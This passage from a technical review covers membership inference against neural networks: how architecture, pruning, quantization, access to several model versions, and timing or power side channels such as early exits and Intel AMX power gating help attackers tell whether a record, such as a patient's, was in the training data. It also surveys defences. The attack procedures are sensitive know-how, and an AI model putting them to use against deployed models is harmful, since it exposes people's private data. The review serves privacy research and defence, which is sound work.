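Few attackers could afford to repeat this experiment on a leading commercial model. Bertran and colleagues note that an attack with many shadow models can cost hundreds of times as much as training the target. An attacker who learned the commercial model's architecture from a side channel would still need the money and data to train the shadow models.

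These results do not cover a language model that a hospital has adapted to its own patients' notes. Adaptation often involves several passes over a small dataset, which makes memorization more likely, but the architecture of such a model would usually be public already.

### Required, helpful or irrelevant

Yan and colleagues were right that a very different shadow model can mislead the attacker, but none of the attacks tested here requires the exact architecture.

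| Kind of attack | The target's architecture is | Effect of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on loss or confidence | Irrelevant | None, but the attack finds almost no members at low FPR |
| A predicted threshold for each record (Bertran and colleagues) | Irrelevant | None |
| Shadow models that teach a general pattern (Shokri and colleagues, Salem and colleagues) | Slightly helpful | A few percentage points of precision and recall, and more if the shadow model is not a neural network |
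| Shadow models that measure each record's difficulty (LiRA, difficulty calibration, Canary, RMIA) | Helpful | Little for a close relative, and up to half of the members found for a distant one |
| Shadow models that imitate the target's answers (GLiRA) | Helpful | Up to a quarter of the members found |
| Any of these against a large language model's original training text | Of little use | Little, since the attack is weak even with the right architecture |

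A side channel helps less than the table suggests, because an attacker who doesn't know the architecture can usually make a good guess. An attacker who expects a hospital to use a standard image classifier can choose a popular one from a likely family and identify perhaps a fifth fewer members than with the right architecture, as with ResNet-34. The loss would probably be greater for a company's own unusual design, but no experiment here tested one, and such designs are also the hardest to reconstruct from side channels.

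Using the right architecture could occasionally decide whether an attack counts as reliable. Jebreel and colleagues set the standard at 95% correct accusations, which requires a TPR of about 17% at 0.1% FPR in the region with 10,000 members. On CIFAR-100, GLiRA's TPR is 17.6% with the right architecture and 14.7% with the wrong one. The right architecture would therefore raise the share of correct accusations from 94.2% to 95.1%, just enough to meet the standard.

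## What compression settings add

An attacker who knows the target's architecture may still train the wrong shadow models, because the target may be a compressed copy of the original network. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker also knows the compression settings. How much this knowledge helps depends on how compression changes the difference between members and non-members.

### Why compression changes the signal

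Pruning can make membership inference harder or easier. A pruned network has fewer weights in which to store the details of individual records, which should make members harder to identify. But engineers usually retrain a pruned network on the original training data, and it can memorize records again during retraining. Suppose a diagnostic network relied partly on a few small weights to fit one patient with very unusual symptoms. Pruning would remove those weights, but retraining on the same patient's record could adjust the remaining ones to fit it again.

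Li and colleagues retrained an image classifier that had 80% of its weights removed. When they used 10% of the original training data, the attack by Shokri and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 61.8% on the reused records and 56.6% on the other training records. When they used 90%, the figures were 59.2% and 57.2%. Retraining on the smaller share therefore exposed the reused records more and the others slightly less.

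Repeated retraining makes the problem worse. Engineers can often get a more accurate network by pruning in several rounds and retraining after each. To remove 60% of the weights in five rounds, for example, they would prune about 17% of the remaining weights each time. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with pruning once to the same sparsity. Membership inference was more accurate against the networks pruned in rounds, and LiRA found more members the longer a network trained on the same data.

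Yuan and Zhang measured how pruning changes a network's outputs for members and non-members. They compared the two groups on the average probability the network gave to the correct class and on sensitivity, which is how much a little random noise in the input changes the outputs. After they removed 70% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it, the gap between members and non-members widened on both measures. The size of the gap varied from class to class.

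The attack, SAMIA, uses all of this information. The attacker trains five shadow models, prunes and retrains them, and records their confidence vectors and sensitivities for known members and non-members. A separate network then learns to tell the two groups apart. It uses self-attention, a technique from language models, to learn which signals matter most for each class. The attacker needs only the pruned network's outputs, but must query the network several times per record to measure sensitivity.

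### Does pruning protect members or expose them?

Researchers disagree about which of pruning's two effects is stronger. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) present pruning as a defence in *Against Membership Inference Attack: Pruning is All You Need*. Their algorithm searches the original network for a smaller one that does not reveal which examples it was trained on. In their experiments, pruning lowered the attack's accuracy by up to 13.6% compared with the baseline, and the pruned networks were about as accurate as the originals.

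Yuan and Zhang reached the opposite conclusion a year later. They tested 255 pruned networks, covering seven datasets, four architectures, four pruning methods and sparsities from 50% to 90%. When a pruned network was about as accurate as the original, the attack usually worked better on the pruned one, and at low sparsity it always did. The risk was greatest when they removed individual weights or used network slimming, which removes whole channels. It was lowest when they removed the filters with the smallest weights.

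Their comparison is biased towards this conclusion because they attacked the pruned networks with SAMIA and the originals with a simple confidence threshold, so some of the extra accuracy could come from the better attack. They also ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. But the wider gap between members and non-members after pruning does not depend on the choice of attack, and it supports their explanation.

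Li and colleagues ran the same membership inference attacks on original and pruned networks, and their results suggest that pruning can either raise or lower attack accuracy. They trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 29 percentage points on the first, which overfitted badly, and by 10 points on the second. Removing 80% of the weights raised the balanced accuracy of the attack by Shokri and colleagues from 65.6% to 68.5% on the first network but lowered it from 60.3% to 57.8% on the second.

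Removing 90% of the weights from the badly overfitted network lowered the attack's accuracy to 61.9%, below its accuracy on the unpruned network. Pruning therefore seems to raise the risk of membership inference when the network overfits and the pruning is moderate, and to lower it when too few weights remain for the network to memorize details of its training data.

The effect of pruning also depends on the metric. At 80% sparsity, the attack on the overfitted network had a higher balanced accuracy than before pruning, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. These rates are too low to support a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that pruning made individual members easier to identify with confidence. A hospital can't assume that pruning its diagnostic model will either protect or expose its patients.

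### Lower precision

Engineers can quantize a network with or without retraining it. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished network, using a small sample of data to choose the scale. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it.

*Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) tested eight attacks on networks quantized by six methods of both kinds. Eight-bit precision had almost no effect on the attacks, and four-bit precision usually had little. For example, RMIA, the attack that compares a record with others from the same population, was 87.1% accurate against a full-precision ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. It was between 81.4% and 87.0% accurate against five of the six four-bit versions. The sixth method, which varies precision between weights, reduced its accuracy to 70.2%.

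Most attacks did little better than guessing against four-bit versions of MobileNetV2 trained on CINIC-10, unlike with the other architectures. Fu and colleagues found that quantization had moved MobileNetV2's outputs for members and non-members closer together, while ResNet-18's outputs for the two groups remained well separated.

Two-bit precision left most attacks little better than random guessing, but it often ruined the network's accuracy. With two of the quantization methods, ResNet-18 classified only about 1% of its own training images correctly, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Attacks can't identify the training images of such a network, but it is too inaccurate to use.

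Better quantization can preserve more of the accuracy. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) rounded weights to as few as 1.58 bits, at which each weight has one of three values (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). They kept the numbers passing between layers at full precision, whereas Fu and colleagues rounded those too. On CIFAR-100, the most accurate method at 1.58 bits reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for the original network.

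LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 37.65% against the full-precision network on CIFAR-100. A method that preserved less accuracy (62.4%) reduced it to 22.0% at two bits and 0.3% at 1.58 bits. Four-bit networks leaked about as much as the full-precision ones.

Zhang and colleagues quantized the target but do not say whether they also quantized the 64 shadow models. If they did not, the low figure at 1.58 bits could be partly due to the difference in precision between the shadow models and the target, and an attacker who quantized the shadow models to match might find more members.

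Measured leakage also depends on the strength of the attack. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the offline version of LiRA, which needs less compute, found almost no members in the two-bit networks. The full version still found 9.8% to 13.1% of them with two of the quantization methods. Testing only the offline version would have suggested that quantization protected the training data.

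Neither paper reports what happens when an attacker guesses the precision wrong. But a full-precision shadow model should imitate an eight-bit target well if their outputs are nearly the same, so knowing the precision probably adds little in the most common case. It could matter more at lower precision, or for a network such as MobileNetV2 whose outputs change noticeably at four bits.

### Attacking without the settings

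Yuan and Zhang directly tested how much the pruning settings matter. They first assumed that the attacker knew the pruning method but not the sparsity, so they pruned the shadow models more or less than the target. The attack's accuracy changed little, and in some cases the wrong sparsity worked better than the right one.

They then assumed that the attacker knew neither the pruning method nor the sparsity. They ran 20 trials for each of the 12 combinations of four image datasets and three architectures. In each trial, they chose both settings at random for the target, and again for the shadow models. The table gives the average share of the attack's accuracy lost compared with an attacker who knew both settings.

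| Dataset | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.77% | 1.63% | 26.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.41% | 6.90% | 2.43% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.60% | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| CHMNIST (images of cancer tissue) | 0.78% | 0.52% | −0.58% |

The loss was under 5% in nine of the 12 cases, and in one the attacker did slightly better without the settings. But these percentages understate the damage, because an attacker who guesses is right half the time. Suppose an attack is right 70% of the time with the correct settings. A 4.77% loss lowers that to 66.7%, removing a sixth of the attack's advantage over guessing, and a 26.83% loss lowers it to 51.2%, removing nearly all of the advantage. A small loss is also less informative if the attack was barely better than guessing even with the correct settings.

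Yuan and Zhang attribute the large losses to poor shadow models. On VGG16 with CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90% to 50% under two of the pruning methods at sparsities of 70% to 90%. Yuan and Zhang call this attack accuracy, but the chart they cite shows the pruned networks' classification accuracy. Either way, an attacker could avoid some of these failures, since a company is unlikely to deploy a network that pruning has ruined. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the attacker test each shadow model on the others and keep the one that works best.

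These experiments do not show what happens when the attacker also has the wrong architecture. Yuan and Zhang state that the attacker cannot see the target's architecture, but they varied only the pruning method and the sparsity. The shadow models almost certainly had the same architecture as the target before pruning, because the paper's *Artifact Appendix* groups them with the original and pruned networks for each dataset and architecture, and says that models with different architectures are independent of one another.

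Other researchers have continued to give the attacker the compression settings. Shang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the basic architecture, pruning method, sparsity and number of rounds, and justify this by citing similar assumptions in earlier work. The assumption suits a test of a defence but, as with the architecture, does not show that the attacker needs the information.

### Access to several versions

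Li and colleagues report much larger gains than any in the previous experiments, but those gains come from querying more than one version of the same network. For example, a company might offer a large, accurate model and a smaller, cheaper copy, and a customer could send the same record to both and compare the answers.

The first attacks targeted each version of the network separately. The main target was a VGG16 classifier trained on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the strongest attack, RMIA, had a true positive rate of 3.4% on the original and 2.3% on a version with 90% of its weights removed. Milder pruning, eight-bit quantization and weight clustering gave between 2.6% and 3.4%. A single compressed network therefore leaked about as much as the original, or less.

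They then attacked the original and a compressed version together. They say this works because compression changes the outputs more for members than for non-members. Suppose the original gives a member's diagnosis a probability of 98% and the compressed version gives it 90%, while a non-member's probability moves only from 90% to 89%. An attacker who sees only the compressed version has to distinguish 90% from 89%, but one who sees both can also compare a drop of eight percentage points with a drop of one.

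To learn what such changes look like, the attacker trains a shadow model, compresses it in the same way as the target, and collects both versions' confidence vectors for known members and non-members. The attacker then trains a classifier on these pairs of vectors and applies it to the target's pairs. The TPR was 25.5% with both the original and the 90%-pruned version, compared with 3.4% for the original alone and 2.3% for the pruned version alone. The original alone is the fairer baseline, since the attacker can query it too, and using both versions raises the TPR more than sevenfold over it.

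Li and colleagues' method needs the full confidence vectors. They also adapted RMIA to attack a model and its 70%-pruned version together, using only the probability of the correct class. The adapted RMIA reached 67.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 84.2% for their own method.

Access to more versions of the classifier helped the attacker further. Li and colleagues made eight compressed copies: four pruned to different degrees, three with clustered weights and one quantized to eight bits. An attacker who could query all eight and the original reached a true positive rate of 95.7%. With the eight copies alone, the rate was 8.8%.

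Access to the original network matters more than the number of compressed versions. The four pruned versions without the original gave a TPR of 2.6%, lower than the 3.4% that RMIA achieved against the 60%-pruned version alone. Li and colleagues compare their result with SAMIA, which is weaker than RMIA on this network, so the gain from several versions looks more consistent than it is.

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 patients, of whom 100 were in the training data. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, every attack wrongly flags about ten of the other 9,900.

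| What the attacker can query | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Members found | Share of flagged people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%-pruned version | 2.3% | 2 | 19% |
| Original | 3.4% | 3 | 26% |
| Original and 90%-pruned version | 25.5% | 26 | 72% |
| Eight compressed versions | 8.8% | 9 | 47% |
| Eight compressed versions and original | 95.7% | 96 | 91% |

If the attacker has only the pruned version, most of the people flagged are not members, and anyone accused could plausibly deny it. If the attacker also has the original, nearly three in four of those flagged are members. Even the strongest attack falls short of the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require, because members are so rare in this example. At this false-positive rate, only 91% of the people flagged would be members even if the attack found all 100 members. If one person in ten were a member, the attack on the original and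 the pruned version would reach about 97% and meet the requirement.

### How much of the gain comes from compression?

Querying any two models trained on the same data might help an attacker, even if neither is compressed. Li and colleagues tested this by training four uncompressed duplicates of the VGG16 classifier with different learning rates, training lengths and random starting points. All four had about the same test accuracy as the original.

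A second model helps membership inference a good deal even if it is uncompressed, but a compressed one helps considerably more. The TPR at 0.1% FPR was between 12% and 17% against the original and one duplicate, and 42% against the original and a 70%-pruned version. With four duplicates it was 20.6%, and with four pruned versions it was 61.3%.

This control doesn't fully separate compression from retraining. The duplicates were trained from scratch, while each pruned version began as a copy of the original and was then trained further on the same data. Isolating the effect of removing weights would also require a copy of the original that received the extra training without being pruned.

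Their results for language models suggest that retraining matters. They adapted two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, to classify the sentiment of sentences, then quantized both without retraining. For BERT, the best TPR at 0.1% FPR was 1.1%, whether the attacker had the original alone or both versions. For GPT-2, it was 2.9% with the original alone and 1.9% with both. The comparison is only suggestive because these networks differ from the image classifiers in many other ways, but Li and colleagues also recommend quantizing without retraining to limit the leak.

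Some image classifiers also showed no gain in TPR. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding a pruned version never gave a TPR above 0.6%, while one attack on the original alone reached 1.2%. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, adding the eight-bit version gave at most 0.8%, compared with 2.2% for a simpler attack. Balanced accuracy still improved slightly in both cases.

Li and colleagues suggest that more complex datasets make members and non-members respond more differently to compression. This doesn't easily explain the weak result on CIFAR-100, which has as many classes as Mini-ImageNet. Another possible reason is that both CIFAR networks already classified at least 99.9% of their training images correctly, so retraining may have had little room to change how they responded to members. The Mini-ImageNet network classified only 91.7% correctly. Consistent with this explanation,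 adding a compressed version again helped greatly on Tiny-ImageNet, where the original network's training accuracy was only 78.9%.

These experiments don't measure how much it helps an attacker to know the compression settings, because Li and colleagues always gave the shadow models the target's architecture and settings. The rise from 2.3% to 25.5% therefore shows how much it helps to be able to query the original, unpruned model. An attacker might learn from a side channel that a hospital's model is 90% pruned, but that would not let them query the unpruned model, which the hospital may never have put online.

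### How an attacker could learn the settings

An attacker who can query several versions of a model may already know their compression settings, since a provider who offers a choice of sizes has a reason to describe them. Li and colleagues give public examples on Hugging Face that are labeled with their precision or degree of pruning. But anyone can download those models, including the weights, so an attacker would not be limited to queries. The attack by Li and colleagues fits a company that sells access to several versions of a private model without releasing any. Such a company might describe its versions only as faster or cheaper.

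Structured pruning makes some layers smaller, and the reduced sizes are part of the architecture. An attacker who extracted them could copy them without knowing that the network had once been larger, but would still have to guess how it was pruned and retrained. Removing individual weights, however, leaves the sequence of multiplications unchanged.

Hardware may take less time to multiply matrices that contain more zeros. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in AMX, the matrix multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors. A series of multiplications took about 15% less time when half the numbers were zero, and 28% less when all of them were. The researchers concluded that the unit probably skips zeros in some way.

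One attack finds the zeros in a neural network's weights. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same server as the victim, sends the network chosen inputs and compares how long the network takes to process them. After 50 minutes, the attack had correctly identified which of 64 weights were zero. It needs neither a shared cache nor the network's outputs, and the researchers report that running the network inside Intel's SGX would not stop it. Intel confirmed the findings.

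Dizani and colleagues attacked only a single-layer network. VGG16 has over 100 million weights, and checking them all at the same rate would take more than a century. An attacker who wants to train similar shadow models needs only the share of weights that are zero. A sample of weights might reveal this share, but sparsity can differ greatly between layers. In a deeper network, the attacker also could not choose the inputs to each layer directly.

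Even an accurate count of zeros would not identify the compression method. In the toy network, pruning set the two smallest weights to zero, but rounding all the weights to a few bits would also set them to zero. An attacker also couldn't tell from the count how long the engineers retrained the network or how many rounds of pruning they used. According to Shang and colleagues' results, these affect how much the network memorizes.

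Precision could also affect timing. According to figures that Dizani and colleagues cite, AMX can do 1,024 multiplications per cycle with 8-bit integers and 512 with a 16-bit format. They did not try to infer a network's precision from this difference. Even if precision becomes easier to detect, as Rakin predicts, learning that a target uses eight bits would probably help an attacker little, because eight-bit networks usually respond to members and non-members almost exactly as the original networks do.

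## When timing reveals membership directly

Some networks do more work on some inputs than on others, so their running time on a record can be evidence that the record was in the training data. A side channel that reveals a model's architecture or sparsity, by contrast, helps with membership inference only if the attacker can use that knowledge to train better shadow models.

### Networks that do less work on easy inputs

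An ordinary network performs the same multiplications for every input, while an adaptive network saves time and energy by doing fewer when the input is easy. In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) describe several adaptive designs, including layer-skipping networks and cascades that try a small model before a larger one.

An early-exit network, also called a multi-exit network, has small extra classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its middle layers. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic network has 24 layers, an exit after layer 12 and a confidence threshold of 95%. If the exit gives one diagnosis a probability of 97%, the network returns that diagnosis and skips the last 12 layers. If the highest probability is 80%, the patient's record goes through all 24 layers.

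A mixture of experts contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks one or a few of them for each input. If the experts differ in size, the running time depends on which ones the router picks.

A network is more confident on members than on non-members at its early exits as well as its last layer, so members tend to pass the confidence threshold sooner. An attacker who can tell which exit a record took has some evidence about its membership, even if the service returns only a label.

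The strength of this evidence depends on how differently members and non-members behave. Suppose 70% of members and 50% of non-members leave early. An attacker who always knows the exit and flags every record that leaves early will have a balanced accuracy of 60%. In general, this attack's balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the two shares. If the network is as confident on new patients as on its training patients, the exit reveals almost nothing, however precisely the attacker measures time.

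### What the exit adds to an ordinary attack

*Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers multi-exit versions of eight architectures, trained on six datasets that include shopping and hospital records. The researchers first ran ordinary membership inference attacks, which did worse against the multi-exit networks than against the same networks without early exits. For example, an attack using the confidence vector was right 71.2% of the time against a plain ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, but 54.1% of the time against the multi-exit versions.

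The researchers attribute this to the early exits, which use fewer layers and so have less capacity to memorize training records. Networks with more exits leaked less, and within a network, later exits leaked more than earlier ones.

They then added the exit each record had taken to the attack's inputs. Members did tend to leave at earlier exits than non-members. On a multi-exit WideResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100, the added input raised the attack's accuracy from 68.0% to 76.8%. It helped much less when the attacker could already see the network's internal calculations.

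If, as before, 10,000 of a region's 100,000 patients are members, and the attack is equally accurate on members and non-members, the exit would raise the share of accusations that are correct from 19% to 27%. Li, Liu and colleagues measured average accuracy rather than TPR at a low FPR, so their results don't show whether the exit helps identify anyone with confidence.

In the first version of the attack, the model reported which exit each record took. In the second, the attacker inferred the exit from the running time. Later exits take longer, so the times fall into one group per exit. The number of groups gives the number of exits, and a record's group shows which exit it took.

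This identified the exit almost perfectly when each network had a graphics processor to itself. When four networks shared each processor, average accuracy ranged from 71% to 99.7%, depending on the network and dataset. The attack still did better than one without exit information.

A customer timing queries over the internet also has to deal with network delays. Li, Liu and colleagues simulated these delays by adding random noise to their timings, and found that averaging more queries removed most of the noise's effect. Akinsanya and Brennan tested a real connection, timing a skin-cancer classifier on Google Cloud from about 700 miles away. With one type of neural network, they could tell from the timing whether a mole was malignant, with 86% accuracy, for almost a quarter of the images. This exposes patients who use the service rather than those in the training data, but it shows that timing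 differences can still be measured over the public internet.

The attack also still worked when the shadow model had a different architecture from the target, with exits in different places. With a WideResNet-32 target and a VGG-16 shadow model, knowing which exit an input took raised the attack's accuracy from 72.1% to 79.4%.

### GATEBLEED

A simple defence is to make every answer take equally long. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can get around this defence. The attack exploits AMX, the Intel matrix unit that also leaks information about zeros.

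To save power, the processor switches AMX off in stages when no program is using it (power gating). Switching it back on takes time, so a multiplication that takes about 50 processor cycles when AMX is fully on can take 20,000 after a long idle period. A program on the same processor core can therefore tell from the speed of its own multiplications whether another program used AMX recently. If a network exits early and then waits to hide this, AMX still powers down during the wait.

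The attacker needs to submit the record and run a program on the same core as the model, but doesn't need to see the model's output. Sharing a core is a stricter condition than sharing a chip, and Amazon's EC2 prevents it for most customers. The leak also appears when the model runs inside Intel's SGX, where the machine's operator could easily share a core with it.

Kalyanapu and colleagues report 99.72% accuracy on an early-exit convolutional network and 81% on an early-exit transformer, but the two figures measure different things. The 99.72% is how often the attack correctly distinguished an early exit from a full run on a six-layer network that reads handwritten digits. The abstract also gives 99% as the accuracy of membership inference on this network, but the experiment in the paper tests only whether the attack can detect an early exit. For membership inference to be as accurate as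 exit detection, nearly all members would have to exit early and nearly all non-members would have to run the full network. That is unlikely, because even simple networks classify new handwritten digits almost as well as those in their training data.

The 81% does measure membership inference. The transformer had 24 layers and could exit after layer 12. The attack correctly flagged 78% of members and wrongly flagged 16% of non-members. In the region with 10,000 members, it would flag 7,800 members and 14,400 non-members, so about 35% of those it flagged would be members.

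In a separate test, the attack always recognized an early-exit transformer's exit. If it did so here too, about 78% of members and 16% of non-members left early. In a follow-up article, also called *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues instead attribute the 81% to a mixture of two experts trained on 784 English sentences. They deliberately made the experts unequal, so that members went mostly to the smaller one, and they call the result an upper bound. On either account, the experiment shows that the leak exists, but not how much a commercial model would leak.

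Mixtures of experts are vulnerable to this attack only if their experts differ enough in size. When one expert had 24 layers and the other had at least eight fewer, the attack always identified which one the network used. With a gap of four layers it was right 82% of the time, and with a gap of two it did no better than guessing. Mixtral, a well-known open mixture of experts, has experts of equal size. Its router also chooses experts for each token rather than once per record. It has no rule that sends inputs the network is confident about to a smaller expert, so even an attacker who knew which experts it chose would not necessarily learn anything about membership.

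### Repairing the power-gating leak

The researchers disclosed the problem to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and Intel confirmed it. In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update, labelled critical, that removes the longest delays. According to the follow-up article, the shorter delays remain, so an attacker on the same core can still infer membership.

A fuller repair would be to reset AMX whenever the core switches programs, so that its state reveals nothing about the previous program. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that this would add less than 2% to both power use and running time when the core switches fewer than ten times a second. At close to a thousand switches a second, it would add 11.6% to power use and 30% to running time.

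Keeping AMX on all the time would use up to 12% more power, and delaying every multiplication as if AMX had been off would slow programs by 35%. The researchers say hiding confidence scores would not help because the attack doesn't use them. They say the same of differential privacy, although it changes the model itself and not just its output.

### When members take longer

Members can also take longer to process than non-members. An object detector finds things such as people or cars in a photograph and draws a box around each. Its neural network usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object, and an ordinary program then removes the duplicates. When the network is more confident, more boxes pass the confidence threshold, so the program takes longer. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) used this effect in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* to test whether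 a set of images was in a detector's training data.

Researchers trained the detector on 2,000 photographs and timed it on those and 2,000 others. The detector was unusually slow on 6.8% of members and 2.9% of non-members. Timing is weak evidence about a single photograph, since flagging the slow ones as members would give a balanced accuracy of only 52%. But among 1,000 photographs, an attacker would expect about 68 slow ones if all were members and 29 if none were, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

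The attack might reveal that a company trained on somebody's whole photo collection. However, the attacker needs other images, some known to be members and others known to be non-members, to learn what is normal for each group.

### Preparatory and direct uses of a side channel

Cache and power attacks that recover a network's architecture aid membership inference indirectly, by helping the attacker build shadow models. In the attacks on adaptive networks and object detectors, the side channel directly provides evidence of whether a particular record was in the training data.

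| | Preparatory role | Direct role |
|---|---|---|
| What the side channel reveals | The model's architecture | How much work the model did on one record |
| When the attacker must observe it | While the model handles any input, often only once | While the model handles each record in question |
| Does the attacker need the model's output? | Yes, for the membership inference that follows | Not always |
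| Which models are exposed | Most networks on hardware the attacker can observe | Only those whose work depends on the input |

A direct attack infers membership without extracting the architecture, so its success doesn't show that membership inference requires the architecture or that knowing it helps.

The direct attacker still needs the record. They must know that the model's running time varies and whether a short time suggests membership, as with early exits, or non-membership, as with the object detector. They also need to know how often non-members finish quickly, which they can estimate from known examples or shadow models. For the power-gating attack, the model must run on AMX. But the attacker doesn't need the number of filters in each layer or most of the other details that architecture extraction tries to recover.

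The same timing measurements can provide information about both architecture and membership. When Li, Liu and colleagues sorted running times into groups, the number of groups revealed part of the architecture, and the group a record fell into was evidence about its membership.

### Which deployed models are exposed

Multi-exit networks are available commercially, but it is unclear how many companies use them. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, report that Amazon and Google let customers deploy them with one click. In real deployments, they inferred which exit each input took from response times with over 99% accuracy. However, their attacker is the cloud company itself, which can time the model more precisely than a customer can. Li, Liu and colleagues cite work on multi-exit networks by Intel, Microsoft and Huawei, some of it aimed at small devices, where saving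 energy matters most.

Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) note in *FedLeaks* that some adaptive networks are not vulnerable to timing attacks, and that an attack's success depends on how strongly the timing varies with the information the attacker wants.

Most well-known transformers have no early exits. In *TranScope*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that GATEBLEED therefore does not work on most modern systems. They measured GPT and BERT models of many sizes and found that running times for members and non-members differed by less than 1.2%.

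An auditor runs the model on their own computer and reads the processor's event counters, which record, for example, how often the processor has to look up where data sits in memory. Kalyanapu and colleagues report that these counts distinguish text like the training data from other text with 98% accuracy. They trace the difference to the tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces. Text like the training data tends to use pieces whose entries lie closer together in memory.

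However, they treat recognizing unfamiliar kinds of text as equivalent to membership inference. In one test, they compared *New York Times* articles from before 2019, which might have been in the training data, with later ones, which could not have been. Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game in which members and non-members come from the same population. If a hospital trained a model on half of its patients' notes, the other half would use much the same vocabulary, so a method that recognizes only familiar kinds of text could not tell the two halves apart.

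## Defences at each step

A defender can stop the attacker from observing the hardware, make the observations misleading, or reduce how much the model reveals about its training data. Only the last helps against an attacker who doesn't need the architecture, such as one who sets a threshold on the model's confidence.

### Blocking observation

Most cloud providers no longer let customers' programs share memory pages, which rules out Flush+Reload but not Prime+Probe. How much this helps depends on the victim's matrix library. In tests by Yan and colleagues, Prime+Probe worked as well as Flush+Reload against OpenBLAS, but much worse against MKL.

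Newer processors also make Prime+Probe harder. Park and colleagues note that modern Intel server chips have a non-inclusive last-level cache, which does not have to hold a copy of everything in each core's private caches. In older designs, an attacker who pushed the victim's data out of the shared cache also removed it from the victim's private cache, and could then see when the victim fetched it again. In newer designs, the private copy can remain, so the victim may reuse the data without leaving a trace in the shared cache. Attacks on such caches are still possible, and Yan co-wrote one in 2019.

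Cache partitioning is more thorough. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology gives each program its own section of the last-level cache, so the attacker and the victim cannot push out each other's data. Yan and colleagues expect this to block their attack, but they did not measure the slowdown. It could be considerable for a neural network, because matrix libraries choose block sizes that fill the cache. With a smaller section, they would need to use smaller blocks and access main memory more often.

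A customer can instead rent a whole machine, but this costs over ten times as much as an on-demand service, based on prices Shao and colleagues collected. Neither measure protects against the machine's operator. Intel's SGX forbids shared memory pages, but Park and colleagues still recovered more than 90% of the architecture on average by interrupting the protected program.

Few programs need power readings, so restricting them causes little disruption. Operating systems hide them from ordinary users, and Park and colleagues report that recent updates to Intel processors also blur them when SGX is on. But Gao and colleagues got similar results from the processor's clock frequency. Kalyanapu and colleagues write that locking the frequency can suppress such attacks, though the processor then can't speed up for demanding work. Locking it did not stop their own attack, which uses the delay when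 Intel's matrix unit, AMX, powers back up.

Defending against an attacker who holds the device requires different countermeasures. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes metal shielding, which is expensive but barely slows the chip, and masking, which combines each secret number with a random one so that power use no longer depends on the secret. Masking protects the weights but probably does little to hide the architecture, because the chip still processes the layers in the same order.

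A provider can also watch for attacks in progress by training a classifier on the processor's event counters. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested three such detectors, which recognized Flush+Flush, a relative of Flush+Reload, with 72% to 99% accuracy but reached at most 10% on the power-gating attack, even after retraining.

### Making the traces misleading

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* proposes two defences against its own attack, which counts calls to a shared framework. One is to run a tiny decoy network that calls the same functions at the same time as the real one, so the attacker sees the calls but can't tell which program made them.

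The other approach is to change the real network. The defender adds layers whose output is the same size as their input, and splits paths that contain shortcuts into several paths without them. The program then computes these paths in random order. The researchers did this to three of the 16 blocks in ResNet-50, which has 173 countable operations.

| Defence | Errors in the attacker's counts | Time per prediction |
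|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 17.9 seconds |
| Decoy with one convolutional layer | 1,282 | 23.8 seconds |
| Larger decoy | 2,211 | 26.3 seconds |
| Extra layers and split paths | 28 | 24.0 seconds |

The decoys ruined the counts but slowed the network by between a third and a half. Changing the network slowed it about as much as the small decoy did and caused far fewer errors.

These figures apply to an attacker who trusts the counts, and one who knows about the decoy might do better. The one-layer decoy raised the count of convolutional layers from about 55 to 369, but the attacker still counted 47 ReLU activations, close to the true 49. In the earlier experiment with 13 networks, the ReLU count was the most useful feature for identifying a network. The researchers suggest varying the decoy over time to make it harder to correct for.

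Yan and colleagues considered changing the matrix library. Turning off block-by-block multiplication would remove the pattern they exploit, but it would make the network very slow. Removing just one optimization would be a milder change, but it would make some dimensions only slightly harder to recover. They also suggest shrinking the matrices, since the attack cannot measure a matrix smaller than a block. This would mainly hide the last few layers of a convolutional network.

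Compiling the network into a standalone program defeats attacks that rely on a shared framework or a known block size, and it also makes the network faster. But Liu and colleagues found that compiled networks leave their own cache patterns, so compilation does not hide the architecture from an attacker who has learned to read them.

### Weakening the membership signal

Even if an attacker knows the architecture, shadow models are useful only if the target treats members and non-members differently. Yuan and Zhang designed a defence, called pair-based posterior balancing, that narrows this difference while engineers retrain a pruned network. The engineers add a penalty to the usual loss:

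total loss = prediction loss + λ × difference between paired outputs

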